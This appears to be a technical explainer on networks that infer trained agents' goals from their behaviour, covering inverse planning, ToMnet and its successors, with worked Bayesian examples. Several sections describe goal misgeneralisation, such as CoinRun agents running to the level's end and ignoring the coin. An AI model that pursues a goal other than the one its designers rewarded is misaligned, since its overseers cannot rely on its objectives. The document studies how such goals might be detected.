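# Neural networks that learn to predict the goals of trained agents from their behaviour

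## Two ways to infer an agent's goal from what it does

An observer network is a neural network that takes a record of an agent's behaviour and predicts that agent's next action, the object it will end up at, or the goal it is pursuing. The network learns to do this from the recorded behaviour of many other agents. This work belongs to a field called machine theory of mind, named after the psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. An older method, inverse planning, computes how an agent would act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal is from what the agent did. A computer can do this calculation exactly on small problems, so inverse planning is a natural standard for judging observer networks.

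Inferring goals from behaviour is of interest partly because it is hard to understand a neural network by examining its internals. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Machine Theory of Mind* that even someone with a complete list of a network's weights can struggle to tell which patterns it exploits or where it might go wrong. People face much the same difficulty with each other, and they manage without inspecting anyone's neurons by watching what others do and forming a rough model of their goals.

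### Agents, rewards and goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions one after another in an environment. The environment's state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a maze, for example, the state includes the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. Each action moves the environment to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over the possible actions.

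A reward is a number that the designers assign to events, say 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust a policy until the agent using it collects a lot of reward. An agent that gets its policy this way is a trained agent. A scripted agent follows a handwritten rule or planning algorithm.

Many agents also see only part of their environment. An agent in a maze may see only the five-by-five block of squares around it, so it acts on what it last saw of the rest, which may be out of date. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore treat the reward and the field of view as properties of the agent, and only the states, the actions and their effects as properties of the environment. Two agents in the same maze can then pursue different objects and see different parts of the maze.

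Designers choose the reward an agent is trained on, but they can't be sure what goal it learns, because several goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must be capable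 of the intended goal in the new setting. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels helped a great deal, but this approach isn't guaranteed to work. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that if the situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong one can still come within a small margin of the best possible reward. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy.

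So the goal of a trained agent is something to infer, and behaviour is the obvious evidence.

### Inverse planning

Inverse planning comes from cognitive science, where Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people interpret one another's movements. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions to take. An observer with a model of planning can work backwards from the actions to the goals that would have made them sensible.

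The calculation starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal g on the list, a planner computes Q(s, a; g), the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there if the goal is g. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches the goal, so Q is minus the expected total penalty for the rest of the journey, including the current step. The planner has to value bad actions as well as good ones, because the inference depends on how bad they are.

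Then comes an assumption that links values to behaviour. Nearly all of this work assumes that agents usually take the best action and sometimes take a worse one, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The standard form, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had used in earlier work, is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. An agent that chooses like this is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β sets how closely its choices track the values: at β = 0 it picks actions at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best one.

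Bayes' rule does the rest. After the observer has seen actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, the probability of goal g is

P(g | a₁…aₙ, s₁…sₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g).

The sign ∝ means the observer computes the right-hand side for each goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities of the environment's responses to an action do not depend on the agent's goal, so they cancel in the rescaling.

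In a small example, an agent stands at 0 on a line and receives a reward of −1 for each step left or right. Goal A is at −3 and goal B is at +3. If the agent is heading for A, stepping left has a value of −3 because the whole trip takes three steps. Stepping right has a value of −5 because the trip then takes five steps (one out, one back and three to the goal). The values differ by 2, so with β = 1, an agent with goal A steps left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and an agent with goal B does so with probability 0.12. If the two goals have equal priors, a single step left raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step left raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98.

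Each step left multiplies the odds of A against B by e², about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same amount, so a step left followed by a step right leaves the odds unchanged. The result depends heavily on the assumed β. At β = 0.5, two steps left raise the probability of A to only 0.73 and then 0.88, because a more erratic agent's steps carry less information. The result also depends on the prior. With the original β, an observer who started out thinking B nine times as likely as A would give A a probability of 0.45 after one step left and 0.86 after two.

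The observer can use the same quantities to predict what the agent will do next. It takes the probability of each action under each goal and averages over the goals, weighted by their current probabilities. This average is called the posterior predictive. On the line, after one step left, the probability of another is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. After two steps left, it is 0.87. It can't go above 0.88 however long the agent walks, because even an observer certain of the goal must allow for the agent's mistakes. Predicting a goal and predicting an action are separate tasks, and an observer can be nearly sure of one and much less sure of the other.

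The results of this method depend on the assumptions built into it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their models the penalty for each movement and the effect of each action in advance. The choice of candidate goals also matters, and a goal missing from the list gets zero probability whatever the agent does. They compared several versions of the model with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through mazes towards marked goals. Versions that allowed the agent to change its goal, or to stop somewhere on the way, matched people's judgements better than a version with one fixed destination, which can treat a detour only as noise. In the line example, an agent that takes two steps left and then four steps right gets a probability of 0.98 for B, but the calculation has to treat the first two steps as mistakes.

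The Boltzmann assumption treats an agent as having the correct value of every available action and making mistakes only when it chooses among them. Real planners often go wrong earlier, because they did not think far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem, then lacks the keys to get any further. They model such an agent as one that does a limited amount of search for a plan, carries out the partial plan it finds, and plans again when that runs out. With this model, the observer also doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every candidate goal in advance, which they consider infeasible for all but the simplest problems.

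Inferring a goal from behaviour requires some assumption about the agent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study, makes this point about the wider problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Any method needs a model of how policy and reward are related, and data from people differ visibly from data generated under the standard models. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward may be systematically wrong.

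When an agent can observe only part of its environment, its beliefs are also unknown. Suppose the agent on the line wants A but cannot see the goals and wrongly believes that A is at +3. It will step right, and an observer who ignores beliefs will conclude that it wants B. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the general remedy, which is to treat the agent's belief as another hidden quantity and sum over the beliefs it might hold. The paper also notes that conventional inverse planning relies on someone to specify by hand which beliefs and goals are possible, and that a specification for one domain rarely works in another.

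Inverse planning can still be useful for trained agents. Langosco and colleagues use the same Bayesian formula to define the goal of a misgeneralising agent. In a small gridworld (a maze made of squares), they treated every accessible square as a possible goal and computed the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent rather than a policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to the place where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun they used an experiment instead. An agent that runs to the right-hand end might be aiming to move right or to reach the wall there, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

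### Learning from a population of agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain replaced the hand-built model of planning with a network, ToMnet, which they trained on the behaviour of many agents (its training population). For each agent, ToMnet takes in some past episodes and sometimes the start of a current one, and summarises them in separate parts of the network. It then outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the object it will consume and the places it will visit. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what the agents went on to do, without giving it their rewards or policies.

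The line example shows how this can give the same answer as Bayes' rule. Take 1,000 agents like the one above, half of them heading for A and half for B. About 440 of the first group and 60 of the second will start with a step left. About 440 of the 500 agents that start this way are therefore heading for A, so a network trained to give accurate probabilities does best by giving A a probability of 0.88. It learns the effects of the step cost and β from the record, without being given either value.

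Statisticians call this amortised inference. They train a network once to map observations directly to conclusions, and each inference then takes a single fast pass through it. The term comes from accounting, where amortising means writing off the initial cost of an asset over time. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes the method as finding a function that returns a nearly optimal answer for any data of the kind it was built for, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every data set. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted this for speed, since an observer that has to keep up with a moving agent doesn't have time to solve a planning problem for each goal.

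The restriction to data "of the kind it was built for" is serious. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) notes that existing amortised methods typically serve one fixed model or a narrow family of models, and that extending them often requires retraining. The paper is about statistical inference in general, but an observer network has the same weakness in principle.

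Learning doesn't always remove the need for a list of goals either. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an observer network for cooperative games that outputs a probability for each of a set of predefined intentions, such as picking up an onion from the onion pile in the cooking game Overcooked. The network learns from correct labels that the game environment supplies, so somebody still had to decide which intentions to name. A network that predicts only actions doesn't need such a list, but a reader has to infer the goal from its predictions.

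### A model of planning or a population of agents

Inverse planning needs a model of how agents plan, and an observer network needs a population of agents to learn from. The debate over which approach is better predates ToMnet. In their earlier paper, Baker and colleagues argued that methods that learn from data how agents behave under each goal need many observations and fail to carry over when the environment changes and the agent has to adapt. A principle of rational action, they argued, yields predictions even for a maze that nobody has seen before. Rabinowitz and colleagues replied, in effect, that someone has to write the principle down, and that this gets harder as the agents and their tasks become more complex.

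Both complaints are still current. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue that the hand-specified dynamics and likelihoods used in inverse planning rarely hold outside controlled settings, and that the internal representations of networks like ToMnet are opaque. Nothing guarantees that any part of those representations corresponds to a belief or a desire, so one can't simply change a belief and see what the network then predicts.

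Two changes to the line example show how the methods can disagree. If goal B moves from +3 to −5, both goals lie to the left, so a step left no longer helps distinguish them. Given B's new position, inverse planning assigns each goal a probability of 0.5, but a network trained only on goals at opposite ends may well still give A 0.88. In the second case, B is back at +3, but through some quirk of their training all the agents step right before heading for either goal. The Boltzmann calculation gives B a probability of 0.88 after that first step, whereas a network trained on those agents would learn to ignore it.

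## How an observer network is built and trained

ToMnet is trained on one prediction exercise, repeated millions of times with different agents. Most later observer networks use the same exercise and overall layout but have different components.

### The training loop

Rabinowitz and colleagues placed their agents in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with walls and four coloured objects in random positions. An agent consumes an object by walking onto it, which ends the episode. If it never reaches one, the episode stops after 31 steps for the scripted agents and 51 for the trained ones. With trained agents, one round of training runs like this:

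1. Pick an agent at random from the training population and take recordings of four complete episodes, each in a different maze.
2. Take another episode of the same agent in a new maze and cut it at a random step. The part before the cut is evidence, the state at the cut is the query, and the part after it supplies the correct answers.
3. Run the network on the evidence and the query to get its predictions.
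4. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse.
5. Average the loss over a batch of 16 agents and change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then start again with new agents.

For scripted agents, the number of past episodes varied between rounds, from zero to five in one experiment and from zero to ten in another. The network learns from the rounds with zero past episodes to make predictions for an agent it has no information about.

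After training, the weights stay fixed. They encode what the agents in the population have in common, and the network computes what is particular to a new agent from recordings of that agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about agents.

They ran the loop for 2 million batches, or 40,000 for the simplest agents, which acted at random. Each batch held 16 agents, so the longer runs used 32 million examples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats Julian Jara-Ettinger's complaint about this figure, that an infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months.

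The 32 million examples came from only 120 trained agents, so each agent appeared more than 260,000 times on average, across many mazes. The researchers made these agents from 30 separately trained networks, turning each network into four agents by swapping the object colours in its input, so that an agent trained to seek blue would seek pink. They had also kept only the 20 best of every 33 training runs, so ToMnet got little practice with agents that had learned their task badly. This is a real gap for an observer that might one day have to recognise a badly trained agent.

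### From recordings to embeddings

ToMnet receives a maze as a stack of 11-by-11 grids. One grid marks the walls, one marks the agent's position, and each object has its own grid. Five more grids encode the agent's action, one for each of the four directions and one for staying put. The grid for the chosen action is filled with ones and the other four with zeros. The observer receives the whole maze even when the agent could see only part of it, and the input doesn't mark which part.

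The first module, the character net, summarises the past episodes. A five-layer convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, processes each time step. An LSTM, which is a network that carries a running summary from one step to the next, then combines the steps, and a last layer reduces the result to a short list of numbers, eight in the experiments with trained agents. The character net does this separately for each episode and adds up the results:

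e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N).

Here τⱼ is the recording of episode j, f is the network just described, and e_char is the character embedding. Addition ignores order, so the order of the episodes doesn't affect the embedding. A sum can also grow with the number of episodes, so the embedding can reflect how much evidence there is as well as which goals it supports. Bayes' rule in logarithmic form is also a sum, in which each observation adds a term to the score of every goal.

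Some later networks take an average instead, including the observer that *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) describes for teams of agents in the cooking game Overcooked. Averaging works with any number of episodes, but ten identical episodes give the same embedding as one, so the embedding doesn't show how many episodes there were. Sequeira and colleagues gave the network exactly four past episodes in every training example, each covering the first 100 steps of a game. When it had four past episodes of a teammate, the observer gave the teammate's true reward settings a probability near 1 from the start of the game. When it had none, the probability rose during the game but on average never passed 0.89. Feeding in behaviour from after step 100 made the predictions worse, presumably because the network had never trained on past episodes from that stage of the game. Sequeira and colleagues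 recommend varying the number and timing of past episodes in training.

The second module, the mental state net, processes the current episode up to the step before the query:

e_mental = g(τ_current, e_char).

The mental state embedding is much larger than the character embedding. It has 32 numbers for every square of the maze, 3,872 in all, and keeps the maze's layout, so it can store information about particular places. If the query is the first state of an episode, the embedding is all zeros.

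The two modules separate an agent's lasting traits from what changes during an episode. Its preferred object and field of view stay the same from episode to episode, while what it has seen of the current maze and whether it has finished the first part of its task can change as it acts. Rabinowitz and colleagues left out the mental state net for agents that act at random and for those that see the whole maze, because the current state contains everything about the episode that could affect what these agents do next.

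### Predictions and losses

The prediction net passes the query state and the two embeddings through shared layers to several output branches, or heads, each with its own loss.

The action head outputs a probability for each of the five actions. Its loss is the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the agent took:

L_action = −log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental),

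where x is the query state, a is the action and π̂ is the predicted policy. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the action a probability of 0.88 has a loss of 0.13, and one that gave it 0.12 has a loss of 2.12. Spreading the probability evenly over five actions always costs 1.61.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. In the earlier example of agents on a line, 88 per cent of those that start with a step left are heading for goal A. A network that predicts A with probability 0.88 after such a step has an average loss of 0.37. If it predicts 0.99, it does slightly better on most of the agents but much worse on the rest, and the average rises to 0.56. If it predicts 0.5, the average is 0.69.

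The consumption head outputs a separate probability for each object that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since an agent may run out of time before it reaches anything. In the mazes for trained agents there was also a fifth object, a subgoal that agents could consume without ending the episode. The loss adds up the surprise over the objects:

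L_consumption = −Σ log p(cₖ),

where cₖ is the fact that the agent did, or did not, consume object k.

The third head predicts where the agent will go. Its target is the successor representation, which records how much of its remaining time the agent spends in each square, with later visits counting for less:

SR(s) = (1/Z) Σ γ^Δ × [1 if the agent is in square s after Δ more steps, otherwise 0].

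The sum runs over the remaining steps of the episode, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Z rescales the values to add up to 1. If an agent on the line walks from 0 to −3 and stops there, the four positions on its way get 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07 with γ = 0.5, and about 0.25 each with γ = 0.99. The successor representation therefore mainly describes the next few steps when γ is low and the whole route when γ is high. ToMnet predicts it for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ SR(s) log ŜR(s), where ŜR is the prediction and the sum runs over the squares and the three discount factors.

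The total loss gives the three parts equal weight. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained versions of ToMnet with modules missing. On held-out trained agents, the consumption loss was 0.36 with neither the character net nor the mental state net, 0.30 with only the mental state net, 0.16 with only the character net, and 0.14 with both, so the information about goals came mainly from the character net. When they gave the full network a different agent's character embedding, the loss rose to 0.78, more than twice the loss with neither net.

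### What stands in for a goal

Of these outputs, the prediction of which object the agent will consume is the closest to a goal. None of them is a goal in the sense of inverse planning, and ToMnet neither receives nor produces a reward function.

An agent that can reach every object with little penalty consumes the one it prefers, but in other mazes it may consume a different one. In one example, an agent whose past behaviour showed a preference for pink starts in a closed chamber with only a blue object. ToMnet correctly predicts that the agent will consume the blue object, which ends the episode and so avoids the penalty for further steps. Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave a fifth of the scripted agents in one experiment a penalty of 0.5 per move, 50 times the usual one, and these agents generally consumed the nearest object. A high predicted probability for blue can therefore mean that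 the agent prefers blue, that it can't reach anything else, or that its penalty for moving is high.

One way to tell an agent that prefers blue from one that avoids walking is to keep the character embedding fixed and change the starting square in the query. The network should give blue a high probability from most squares for the first agent, while its prediction for the second should change with the nearest object. Rabinowitz and colleagues mapped the most probable object for each starting square, and the maps for the two kinds of agent were clearly different.

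No choice of query can separate goals that always led to the same outcome in the training data. Suppose someone trained an observer on the CoinRun agents with a head that predicts whether the agent gets the coin, and every training level had the coin at the right-hand end. The head could be almost perfectly accurate without any information about whether the agents were after the coin or the end of the level. The consumption head also has a fixed set of outputs, one for each kind of object, so a goal such as sitting in a corner would show up only in the predicted actions and squares.

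### Where the labels come from

ToMnet's three standard outputs can be trained from recordings of behaviour alone. The recorded action is the label for the action head, and the rest of the episode supplies the labels for the other two. Someone still has to decide which objects count as consumable, but the labels don't require knowing why the agent acted as it did.

Training other outputs requires information from inside the agent. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained an observer to predict an agent's preferred colour and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up. Their agents were scripted, and at every training step the script passed its current intention to the observer as a label. These labels are exact because the intention is a variable in the agent's program.

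A trained agent has no such variable, so Sequeira and colleagues took their labels from the reward function. They had trained their cooking agents with different reward weights. A "cook", for example, earned 5 points for putting an onion in a pot and lost 5 for picking up a dish. Their observer predicts whether each of a teammate's weights is negative, zero or positive. But these labels describe what the designers rewarded. If a teammate's training had produced a different goal, as happened in CoinRun, the label would be wrong, and the observer would learn to associate the teammate's behaviour with the intended goal. Labels based on behaviour are safer for detecting goal misgeneralisation.

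Labels for beliefs are even harder to get. Rabinowitz and colleagues added an extra output to the agents themselves and trained it to estimate where each object was. This output uses the same internal state as the policy but does not influence what the agent does. ToMnet then learned to predict the estimates from the agents' behaviour. The researchers doubt that this approach will scale in its current form, because it needs access to the beliefs of the agents used in training, and no observer could predict an agent's beliefs about everything.

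### The information bottleneck

The character embedding is a natural place to look for what the network has inferred about an agent. For scripted agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues used an embedding of two numbers, and plotting it separated the agents by preferred object. For trained agents, the network did not train well with only two numbers, and when the researchers used eight, they could hardly make out any structure in the embedding.

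They got a readable embedding with a variational information bottleneck, a technique that charges the network for the information it stores. Instead of a single value for each of the eight numbers, the character net outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The prediction net then receives a random sample from the bell curve that they define. A penalty is added to the loss:

L_bottleneck = β × D_KL(q ‖ p),

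where q is the distribution that the network outputs, p is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far q is from p. For each number in the embedding it comes to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information because it is the same random noise for every agent. To record something about an agent, the network has to move the mean or narrow the spread, which increases the divergence. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 3.8. Recording the information is worthwhile only if it improves the network's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, which is scaled by the factor β. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01 over the first 500,000 steps, so that the network could learn to predict before it had to limit the information it recorded. They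 applied the same penalty to the mental state embedding.

With the penalty in place, four of the eight numbers carried only noise. Two others separated the three kinds of trained agent in the population, and the last two separated agents by the object they preferred. For agents that couldn't see the maze, and so couldn't act on a preference, the network left the last two numbers at a standard normal distribution.

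The numbers kept by the bottleneck have no labels. The researchers could tell that one pair represented the preferred object because they knew each agent's preference and coloured the plot by it. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, even with three stacked levels of compressed variables in an observer for walks across a campus map with 3,185 locations. The stacking improved the predictions, but nothing tied the variables to actual beliefs or desires.

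### Traits as fast weights

In ToMnet the character embedding is one more input to the prediction net. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an agent's character should instead change how the prediction net works. For example, a state feature indicating that the red key is to the left should raise the predicted probability of a left turn for an agent that prefers red, but make little difference for one that prefers blue. A layer that receives the feature and the embedding side by side can only add their contributions, so the network has to model how they interact in later layers.

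Their network, Trait-ToM, multiplies them directly. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the character embedding and outputs the weights of two layers in the prediction net:

h = σ(W₁ z + b₁), e_pred = W₂ h + b₂.

Here z summarises the state and the mental state embedding, σ is now a nonlinear function, and the output heads take e_pred as input. In Trait-ToM, W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are fast weights, which the hypernetwork computes for each agent from that agent's past behaviour, whereas an ordinary network would keep them fixed after training.

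Nguyen and colleagues compared Trait-ToM with a ToMnet of about the same size in a maze with coloured keys and doors. There were 32 types of scripted agent, which differed in preferred colour, field of view and search method. Half searched at random until they found their target, and the other half guessed where it was and went to check. In the mixed condition, both observers trained on all 32 types together. In two sequential conditions, they trained on one kind of agent for 30,000 rounds, then on the next, without returning to earlier kinds. The table gives the percentage of intentions that each observer predicted correctly, averaged over six runs.

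| Training | Agents predicted | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Wanderers | 88 | 91 |
| Mixed | Guessers | 76 | 82 |
| Sequential, guessers first | Wanderers | 53 | 56 |
| Sequential, guessers first | Guessers | 53 | 56 |
| Sequential, wanderers first | Wanderers | 37 | 47 |
| Sequential, wanderers first | Guessers | 47 | 55 |

Trait-ToM did better in every row, with the biggest gains in the last condition. Its advantage in predicting single actions was smaller. In the mixed condition it predicted 61 per cent of the guessers' actions correctly against ToMnet's 60, a difference within the variation between runs. The order of training mattered far more than the architecture. ToMnet's accuracy in predicting the wanderers' intentions fell from 88 per cent to 37 when it was trained on the agent types one after another, and a random choice among three intentions would get 33. Much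 of the accuracy therefore depends on the first step of the training loop, drawing a fresh mixture of agents for every batch.

### Graphs and transformers

A stack of grids suits a maze made of squares but is awkward for a scene with solid objects and continuous movement. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark of 3D animations modelled on experiments with infants, introduced ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet that represents the scene as a graph. The agent and every object and obstacle each have a node, which records its type, colour and bounding box. The network predicts the agent's whole path, and its loss is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. A drawback of this loss for inferring goals is that, if an agent is equally likely to go left or right around a wall, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error runs between the two routes, where the agent will never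 go.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) added spatial relations to the graph. In its network, IRENE, the links between nodes show which things are next to each other, in line, or to one side, and each type of relation has its own weights. A transformer then summarises each of eight past episodes. In a transformer, every step of a sequence can draw directly on every other step, whereas an LSTM passes information from one step to the next.

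The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests whether an observer that has watched an agent finds an unexpected continuation harder to predict than an expected one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. IRENE scored 75 per cent on a task that requires connecting preferences to particular agents, while earlier networks had scored about 50. But on the basic task of recognising which object an agent prefers, IRENE scored 49 per cent and an earlier transformer that worked directly on the video frames scored 81, so better encoding of a scene evidently doesn't guarantee better inference about goals.

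More recent designs use transformers throughout. In their 2026 study of simulated pedestrians, Doering and colleagues used one transformer for ten of a person's past walks, another for five recent walks and a third for the start of the current walk. A final network predicts which of 24 destinations the person is heading for. The separate input for recent walks lets the observer pick up changes in habits, which ToMnet's sum can't register because it ignores the order of episodes. For example, someone who often visited a café but has lately stopped going may believe that it has closed. However, the observer's only input is coordinates. ToMnet receives the walls of every new maze, whereas an observer like this one has to learn a single map during training and would presumably need retraining for another town.

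Bigger and more flexible networks also have more ways to score well without inferring anything about the agent. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites evidence that the gains of ToMnet and its successors may come partly from memorised patterns. To leave fewer shortcuts, the paper's own version, ToMnet-N, drops the mental state net and predicts one action at a time. But this also discards evidence, and in Rabinowitz and colleagues' tests on held-out trained agents, the action loss was higher without the mental state net (0.86) than with it (0.73).

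### Networks that take the goal as an input

All the networks described so far have a fixed set of outputs, so adding a new kind of goal means changing the network and training it again. Two designs from 2026 avoid this by making the goal an input. The network learns how agents with a given goal behave, and candidate goals are then compared using Bayes' rule or a similar score, as in inverse planning.

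*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible path through many small corrections. For each candidate goal, given as a pair of coordinates, the model generates a path to that point while a correction term pulls the path towards the positions observed so far. Bayes' rule then converts the results into a probability for each candidate. The list of candidates can change without retraining, but the observer still needs a list and can only be used in the environment it was trained in.

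Cross-entropy loss doesn't itself favour putting all the probability on one goal when the path so far fits several, although they also object to ordinary classifiers on the grounds that training with it has this effect. In the line example, where 88 per cent of the agents are heading for A, giving A a probability of 0.99 produces a higher average loss than giving it 0.88. A network can still become overconfident if it has too few recordings and memorises how each one ended.

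*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) extends goal prediction to groups of agents, where the observer must work out which agents are on each team and what each team's goal is. It trains a single transformer policy that takes a candidate team and a candidate goal as inputs, and uses it to score any combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. A block-stacking test had 7.15 million complete hypotheses by the last step, but a search that ruled out whole groups of them at once had to build only ten to find the same best answer.

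## What the network computes: Bayesian inference with the training population as prior

If ToMnet trains on enough agents, its predictions should approach those of an exact Bayesian observer whose prior is the training population, even though it has no planner and nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. The counting argument in the line example showed this for one step and two goals. The general proof is short, and its steps also show when it stops applying.

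### Why minimising surprise leads to Bayes' rule

Let θ stand for everything that determines how an agent behaves, such as its goal, its field of view and its habits. P(θ) is the share of the training population with those traits. D is the evidence that the network receives, which consists of the recordings and the query state, and y is the agent's next action. The network outputs q(y | D). Its expected loss over the population is

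L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_D P(D | θ) Σ_y P(y | θ, D) × [−log q(y | D)].

The network never receives θ, so the term in square brackets is the same for all agents that produce the same evidence. Summing over θ first gives

L(q) = Σ_D P(D) Σ_y P(y | D) × [−log q(y | D)], with P(y | D) = Σ_θ P(θ | D) P(y | θ, D).

P(y | D) is the posterior predictive, with the agents in the population in place of a list of goals. For any particular D, the inner sum splits into two parts:

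Σ_y P(y | D) × [−log q(y | D)] = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ q).

The entropy H(P) is the average surprise of an observer that predicts with P(y | D) itself, and it does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals P. The posterior predictive therefore has the lowest possible loss, and any other predictor's excess loss is its average divergence from the posterior predictive. In the line example, predicting 0.99 instead of 0.88 adds 0.19 to the loss, which is the divergence between the two predictions. The same argument applies to the consumption head if y records whether the agent consumed an object.

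In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive the result for sequence predictors in general. They point out that the training data already follow Bayes' rule, because among all training examples with the same evidence D, the agents that produced them occur in the proportions P(θ | D). The network therefore only has to fit how often each outcome followed D, and nobody has to write down a prior or compute a posterior.

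The proof concerns the minimum of the expected loss, which a real network may not reach. Ortega and colleagues assume a large training sample, a network that can represent the posterior predictive and has enough memory to hold the relevant evidence, and training that finds the minimum. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) similarly assumes an expressive enough network and training that fully converges.

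On small problems these conditions seem easy to meet. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks with known exact solutions, such as predicting the next of three symbols whose frequencies differ from episode to episode. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and runs with different starting weights converged on the same behaviour. Capacity mattered, however. Performance dropped sharply in networks that received only the last few observations. Widening the window to the whole episode restored nearly all of it on some tasks but not on others.

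### The prior in the weights, the evidence in the embedding

The weights stay fixed after training, so only the embeddings can hold evidence about a particular agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore describe the weights as corresponding to a prior and the agent's embedding to a posterior.

An embedding needs to keep only a sufficient statistic of the recordings, a summary that contains everything relevant to the prediction. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads after n_H heads in t tosses is (n_H + 1)/(t + 2). The observer therefore needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses, and should be in the same state after heads then tails as after tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the lattice of counts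 in the exact solution.

Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks often store more information than prediction requires. A network may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the two sequences support the same predictions, because log loss alone does not penalize keeping them separate. The information bottleneck described earlier does penalize stored information, which may be why it made ToMnet's embeddings readable.

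### ToMnet and the random agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet with an exact Bayesian answer in their simplest experiment. The agents moved around the usual mazes, but their actions did not depend on the maze. Each agent chose every action at random, according to its fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put.

The researchers drew each agent's action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α sets how even the lists tend to be. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time, though the favoured action varies from agent to agent. With α = 3, most agents mix all five actions. The researchers called agents drawn with the same α a species, and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each. The network received between zero and ten of an agent's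 past episodes, each cut down to a single state and action, and predicted the agent's first action in a new maze.

The exact answer has a simple form. If an agent has taken action a on n_a out of n occasions, the posterior predictive is

P(next action is a) = (n_a + α) / (n + 5α).

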